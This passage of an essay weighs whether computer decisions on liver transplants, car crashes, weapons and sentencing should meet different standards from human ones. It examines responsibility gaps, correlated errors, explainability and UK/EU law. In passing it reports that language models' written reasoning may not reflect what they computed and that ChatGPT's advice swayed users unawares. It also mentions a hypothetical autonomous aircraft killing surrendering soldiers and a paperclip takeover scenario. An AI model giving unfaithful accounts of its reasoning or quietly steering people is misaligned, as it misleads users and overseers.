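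The objection that machines can't feel is harder to assess, because disproving it would require showing that a machine has feelings, and nobody knows how to do that. But the objection may combine two concerns that researchers could separate. Some people may think that a decider who feels nothing will be careless, and a long record of careful decisions should reassure them. Others may think that a child's death ought to matter to whoever chooses, and no record would be enough for them. Whether this second view is a bias depends on whether Véliz or Semler is right about what feeling adds to moral judgement, and experiments on public opinion can't settle that.

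The experiments also did not cover people with something at stake. Bigman and Gray's participants had no connection with Jason, and his parents might have cared much more about a success rate of 95 per cent, or much less. If the two boys' claims are equal, neither choice is an error, so there is no success rate to reassure their parents. They could ask only whether the computer chose fairly, whether the outcome mattered to anyone, and who would answer their questions afterwards.

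## Whether machine decisions should meet different standards

People who disagree about whether a computer should meet a higher standard than a doctor are often judging different things. Some are judging whether the act, such as giving the liver to the older boy, was right. Others are judging whether the agent who chose him had good reasons and deserves praise or blame. Still others are judging the hospital's procedure for making such decisions, including which facts count, who checks them and whether a family can appeal.

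These judgements can differ. Suppose the older boy is much sicker, and a doctor picks him because his father bribed her. She has chosen the right boy for a corrupt reason, and the procedure failed to stop her. If a careful doctor instead picks the younger boy because a laboratory swapped two blood samples, she has chosen the wrong boy but doesn't deserve blame, because the fault lies in the procedure. If the hospital tossed a coin and the older boy won, the liver would go to the right boy by a bad procedure, since the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on how sick either boy is.

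Families may care how a decision is made even when it goes against them. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) cites research in legal and organisational psychology suggesting that people care whether a decision meets standards of justice, as well as whether it benefits them.

### The parity argument

The British philosopher R. M. Hare held that anyone who calls an act wrong must say the same of any act like it in every relevant respect. Applied to the liver, this gives a simple argument for treating the doctor and the computer alike:

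1. Whether it is right to give a boy the liver depends on the boys' claims, what will happen to each of them, and what else the hospital could do.
2. All of this is the same whether a doctor or a computer picks him.
3. So if it is right to give him the liver when the doctor picks him, it is also right when the computer does.

Peter Winch would reject the first premise for some choices, because he thought what Captain Vere ought to do depended partly on what Vere could live with. But a hospital tries to keep its decisions from depending on who is on duty, so the premise is plausible for hospital decisions. The argument also works if a computer's output isn't an act, because the hospital still acts when it follows the output.

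The conclusion covers only the act. A medical student and a consultant may reach the same correct diagnosis, and the hospital can still insist that a second doctor check the student's. Similarly, a hospital could accept that the computer picked the right boy and still require more of the computer than of the doctor, provided something about computers justified this. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* sets a fair test for such claims in its discussion of trolley problems and car crashes. Any difference cited between two cases must affect what people should conclude about them.

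### Choices made in advance

A driver who sees a child run into the road has about a second to react. If she swerves and hits a cyclist, most people will excuse her because she had no time to think. The engineers who decide what a self-driving car should do have months, and can consult colleagues and lawyers. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids drew attention to this difference in "The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars" (2016) and questioned how much trolley problems can teach engineers. Nyholm points out in "The Ethics of Crashes with Self-Driving Cars" (2018) that no car can be perfectly safe, so someone has to program it for crashes.

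Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes two further differences between trolley cases and real crashes. The bystander in a trolley case knows exactly what each option will do, while engineers must work with probabilities. Philosophy teachers also tell students to ignore who might go to prison, but nobody can ignore that after a real crash. When a Google car hit a bus in 2016, Google admitted partial responsibility and promised to improve its software. Tesla denied all responsibility for a fatal crash the same year.

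Engineers who have time to plan have one less excuse, which affects how much blame they deserve. Time to plan can also affect which rule is right, and sometimes it favours a rule that sacrifices someone. Suppose a car will hit either a group of five people or one person alone, and none of the six knows beforehand which position they will be in. Each has a five in six chance of dying if the car hits the group and a one in six chance if it hits the person alone. All six could reasonably agree in advance to a rule that protects the group, although the person alone would object at the time. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin made a similar argument in 2015. The argument is weaker when people know something about their chances. For example, a man who always cycles alone has less reason to accept a rule that protects cars full of passengers.

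Engineers may seldom need such a rule. Nyholm describes Rebecca Davnall's argument that when a car is working normally and can't avoid a crash, braking hard is always safer than swerving. If so, safety depends on good brakes and sensible speeds. He also mentions the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to say whom she would save with a single lifeboat and asked why nobody had provided more. Her question is little help to a surgeon who must allocate one liver immediately, but a committee with a year to write the rules could reasonably ask it, and could also campaign for more donors.

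The best reply is that people also plan human decisions in advance. The committee that wrote the UK's liver rules would have had just as long to think if clerks were going to apply them by hand. And if a doctor asks a language model to choose between two patients, nobody has fixed its answer beforehand. The higher standard should therefore apply to people who have time to deliberate over life-and-death choices, whatever they use to carry them out. Chen and Xie's participants may have felt this when they were less willing to approve of engineers programming the sacrifice than of a robot making it.

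### One rule for thousands of patients

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) cites scale as a reason to examine algorithms more closely than people, since an algorithm makes identical decisions across thousands of cases. Its mistakes therefore tend to occur together.

Suppose a health service makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. It should expect 50 mistakes whoever decides, but the number could vary much more if one mistake makes others likely. A standard formula gives the typical distance from the average (the standard deviation):

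spread = √[n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)]

Here n is the number of decisions, p is the chance that each is wrong, and r is the correlation between mistakes, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always occur together. With a thousand doctors whose mistakes are independent, the spread is about 7, so they will usually make between 36 and 64 mistakes. If r is only 0.1, the spread is about 69. If r is 1, there is a 95 per cent chance of no mistakes and a 5 per cent chance of a thousand.

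Someone who cares only about the average number of mistakes has no reason to prefer either system. But correlated mistakes can also fall repeatedly on the same kind of patient. Arvind Narayanan and colleagues gave an example in "Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?" (2024). The Transplant Benefit Score counted only five years of survival. A thirty-year-old who might live another forty years with a new liver got no credit for the last thirty-five, and the same limit applied to every young adult the program scored. If individual doctors had undervalued young patients, some of those patients might have found a more sympathetic doctor at another hospital.

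Scale has advantages too. Two patients with the same medical facts get the same score in Leeds and in London, and a correction to the program helps everyone at once. *Beyond Explanation* adds that exact scores allow precise tests. If an applicant scores 0.73 and needs 0.80, an investigator can change one fact and see whether the score reaches 0.80. The same test wouldn't work on a doctor, because she would remember the patient when asked to judge him again with a different age.

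Doctors can also make the same mistake together. For years many transplant centres required patients with alcohol-related liver disease to stop drinking for six months before they could join the waiting list, although the evidence for that period was weak. Widely shared rules therefore need more testing than individual judgements, whether people or computers apply them. In practice this means testing computers more, because they usually apply one rule to more people and are easier to test.

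### When nobody is to blame

Another worry is that nobody may deserve the blame when a machine chooses wrongly. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people can't be responsible for a learning machine's actions if they can no longer predict them. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

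Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, develops the argument with an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft makes no targeting error. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding the soldiers as prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly answer for this:

1. The programmers designed the aircraft to choose for itself, so they are no more responsible than parents are for the crimes of their grown-up children.
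2. The commander sent it out, but his orders didn't determine what it attacked.
3. The aircraft isn't responsible, because nobody can punish it.

Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He considers this the least that people owe an enemy, whose relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the death and why it happened. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but argues that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame.

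The main weakness in Sparrow's argument is the inference that people who can't predict what a machine will do aren't responsible for it. A man who lets a dog with an uncertain temper loose in a playground can't predict whether it will bite anyone, but he is responsible for taking the risk. Much the same is true of a commander who uses an aircraft knowing that it sometimes attacks surrendering soldiers. The argument is stronger when people have taken every reasonable precaution and the machine still does something terrible. Then perhaps nobody is to blame, as with the careful doctor and the swapped blood samples.

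Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever such a machine did. Before the program was switched on, the hospital's director could promise to answer for its choices. The parents would then have someone who could answer their questions and offer the sorrow that Williams's view suggests they are owed. The promise would not make the director guilty of a mistake that nobody could have prevented, so it might not satisfy people who want punishment. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, argues that engineers should try to build military robots that respond to criticism and blame, so that punishing them could make sense.

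A hospital should also avoid creating a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A junior doctor who has thirty seconds to approve each of the computer's choices would be in this position. Anyone held responsible for a decision must have enough time, information and authority to change it.

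The gap barely exists for the UK's fixed list of priorities, because the program does what the committee wrote and the committee can explain why. The gap is more serious for a system that learns, but the hospital can deal with most of it by deciding, before using the system, who will answer for it.

### Being killed or sentenced by a machine

Some people would object even if a machine never made a mistake and someone always answered for it. In a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then its expert on unlawful killings, argued that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a machine can't grasp what it is taking from the person it kills, so it treats him as an object. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether understanding a death requires feeling.

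The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that such weapons don't threaten their victims' dignity any more than conventional weapons with similar effects. When a shell fired from twenty kilometres away kills a soldier, nobody has considered him as an individual. Sparrow's earlier paper suggests an answer, since he thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. But then the objection depends on responsibility again, and a commander could take responsibility for the machine.

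Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concedes that the strongest version of his argument requires us to see the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a tool that soldiers use, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, as it does with the treatment of dead bodies. Sparrow thinks this is still enough to justify banning such weapons. Conventions can matter a great deal to the people who live by them, but they can change. A soldier might also reasonably prefer a machine that was less likely to kill him by mistake.

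The objection is more persuasive about criminal sentences, because a sentence expresses condemnation as well as taking away someone's liberty. A machine that doesn't understand what the defendant did or what prison is like can't condemn him, even if it might choose the appropriate number of years. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a computer's estimate that he was likely to reoffend. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to let them determine the sentence. A judge who understands the score, adopts the sentence as her own and explains it to the defendant can still condemn him.

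The boy who doesn't get the liver isn't being told that he did something wrong or that his life is worth less, so the argument about sentencing has little force in his case. It would have more force if the score marked an adult down for drinking, because she might reasonably take this as a judgement on how she had lived. She might then want to hear the decision from someone who understood what it was like to try to stop.

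### What counts as an explanation

The most direct philosophical arguments about double standards concern transparency. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A doctor can give reasons for choosing the older boy, but she may not know what really influenced her, and nobody asks to examine her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should likewise have to give ordinary reasons. They draw on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining what something does by treating it as having beliefs and aims.

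Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, people who want these systems to be more transparent are mistaken.
3. So those people are mistaken.

Hill rejects the second premise. He argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable, are similar from person to person, and won't lead anyone to destroy humanity. Those in AI systems vary more, change faster, and might discriminate in new ways that nobody thinks to look for. Hill doesn't regard demanding transparency from AI as a double standard, because he would demand the same from a strange new kind of human whose decisions were as unpredictable.

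Hill's most dramatic example, an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, is speculative. Some language models change their answers when someone reorders the patients or rewords the question, which is more ordinary evidence for his point. People are sensitive to wording too, but hospitals have much more experience of how doctors go wrong than of how each new model does. This is a reason to ask more of unfamiliar systems, but not of the UK's fixed list, which anyone can read.

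Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in "Algorithmic and human decision making" (2022). One of their arguments concerns the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. An automatic system pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In the language of beliefs and aims, the system wrongly believed that the nose was too high and tried to lower it. This description is accurate, but it omits the design's reliance on a single sensor, which is what investigators most needed to know. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can redesign an algorithm much more easily than a brain, so they are more responsible for how it works.

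They also argue that some systems can't give ordinary reasons. A network that recognises dogs might combine pixel colours in a way that doesn't correspond to any belief a person could state. Software can produce an approximate explanation in familiar terms, but this may not match what the network computed. The experiments on hints suggest that the reasoning language models write can have the same problem.

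The liver score is a good test of the dispute. Suppose a thirty-year-old woman asks why she keeps being passed over for a transplant, and the hospital tells her that other patients would gain more from one. This is an ordinary reason, and it is true by the program's own measure. But she can't challenge the decision properly unless she knows that the program ignored any gain beyond five years. Günther and Kasirzadeh are right that she needs to know something about the design. She doesn't need the code, though, and a doctor who used the same limit should also explain it to her.

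The disagreement is smaller than it appears. In later work, Zerilli argues that explanations in terms of beliefs and aims will often be enough, and considers when people need deeper ones. Investigators need them, for example, to stop a failure from happening again. They examine human failures in the same way, by asking whether a surgeon had slept or could see the monitor.

Other writers would base the standard on what the person affected needs. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) holds that unexplained decisions threaten people's control over their own lives, whoever makes them. A job applicant who learns that her references were unconvincing can find better ones, whether a committee or a computer rejected her. According to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), a right to an explanation should depend more on whether a decision has serious long-term effects on someone's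 life than on whether an algorithm was involved. By either standard, the families of both boys should get an explanation, whether a doctor or a computer made the decision.

### The careful and competent driver

British law sets a demanding test for self-driving cars. Section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer with them than without them.

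A self-driving car could meet the second aim without meeting the first. Suppose an average driver injures someone once in every million miles, a careful driver once in three million, and a self-driving car once in two million. Replacing average drivers with self-driving cars would halve injuries, but the cars would still be less safe than a careful driver. Clinch and Chamberlayne note in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous Vehicles Statement Of Safety Principles Consultation* that an average driver may be tired or distracted, so the Act sets a higher standard.

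The law already expects the same of people, so this is not the double standard it appears to be. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, careless driving means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. But the law enforces the standard differently for people and machines. A person can pass one test at seventeen and drive for fifty years, and usually faces prosecution only after a lapse. A self-driving car has to meet the standard before it gets permission to drive, and the transport secretary must then assess the whole fleet every year. Checking the cars first is justified partly because a manufacturer's mistake can affect many of them.

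The standard does not yet apply. The government began consulting on a draft on 17 June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026), and the consultation closed on 9 September. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026) reports that officials will analyse the responses and Parliament must approve the final statement. Under the Act, the transport secretary can't authorise any vehicle until the statement is in effect.

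One of the draft's ten principles for vehicle behaviour is that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. A car that was safer overall but worse at detecting wheelchairs might fail, so this principle addresses one of the main dangers of correlated mistakes. Another part of the draft says that a vehicle should try to minimise potential harm when a risk arises, but none of the ten principles is a rule for choosing between victims. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* reports that the government decided explainability didn't need its own principle. Cars would thus be judged mainly by what they do on the road.

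### A right to a human decision

European Union law also sets different rules for decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, people usually have a right to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. The rules are stricter for decisions based on health data.

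Much depends on how the word "solely" in Article 22 is read. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A hospital couldn't necessarily avoid Article 22, then, by having a doctor sign whatever the computer recommended. The UK rewrote its version of the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits more automated decisions but keeps tighter limits where health data are involved. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

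The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) examined what this could mean for systems that find statistical patterns without giving reasons. The Court of Justice gave a partial answer in 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of a credit assessment. It ruled that a mathematical formula isn't enough and that people must get an intelligible account of how the system used their data. Telling them how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. The ruling is close to Zerilli's position because it puts usable reasons ahead of technical detail, though the explanation must still describe the procedure actually used.

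Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," National Law Review, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

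The Act does not aim to cover software that only applies rules written entirely by people, so it would probably exclude a liver program that uses a fixed list of tiers but might cover one that uses a score learned from patients' records. This distinction is sensible if the worry is unpredictability, but less so if the worry is scale, because a bad rule written by a committee can harm just as many patients.

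Human oversight may also achieve less than lawmakers assume. Ben Green, an American researcher, reviewed such policies in 2022 and concluded that people are often unable to provide the oversight they require. His conclusion is consistent with the experiment in which ChatGPT's advice swayed people who thought they had made up their own minds. Requiring a human decision can still be worthwhile if it gives a family someone to question, but a hospital shouldn't assume that it makes decisions more accurate.

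### The doctor's duties and the computer's

Applied to the two boys, these standards would require the following:

| Standard | If the doctor chooses | If the computer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Give the liver to the boy with the stronger claim, if there is one | The same |
| Advance choice | Give reasons that were sound in the time she had | The people who set the rule justify it and consider alternatives before using it |
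| Scale | Colleagues review some of her decisions | The hospital tests the program on different groups of patients and keeps checking it |
| Responsibility | She answers for her choice | A named person with power to change the system answers for it |
| Dignity | She considers each boy as an individual | Someone who understands the loss hears each family's objections |
| Explanation | State her reasons and any conflict of interest | State the reasons, the main limits of the design and which facts would have changed the result |
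| Careful and competent | Choose as well as a rested, well-trained doctor would | Show the same before the hospital relies on it |
| GDPR and AI Act | No special rule about automation applies | Where the laws apply, a person can review and reverse the choice |

Some of the differences come from what people can reasonably ask of the program and the doctor. The hospital can run the program on ten thousand past cases before using it, but it can't do this with a doctor. Only the doctor can take a bribe or have met one boy's mother in the corridor, so only she needs to declare conflicts of interest.

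If the boys' claims are equal, the standard of a careful and competent doctor doesn't determine which boy to choose. Two such doctors could choose different boys without either making a mistake. The hospital can still insist that both boys have a fair chance and that nobody invents a reason afterwards. The doctor would have to admit that she could just as well have chosen the other boy. The computer's report would have to show that the scores differed only in the fifth decimal place, and a person would have to decide whether to treat that difference as a reason, draw lots, or choose herself.
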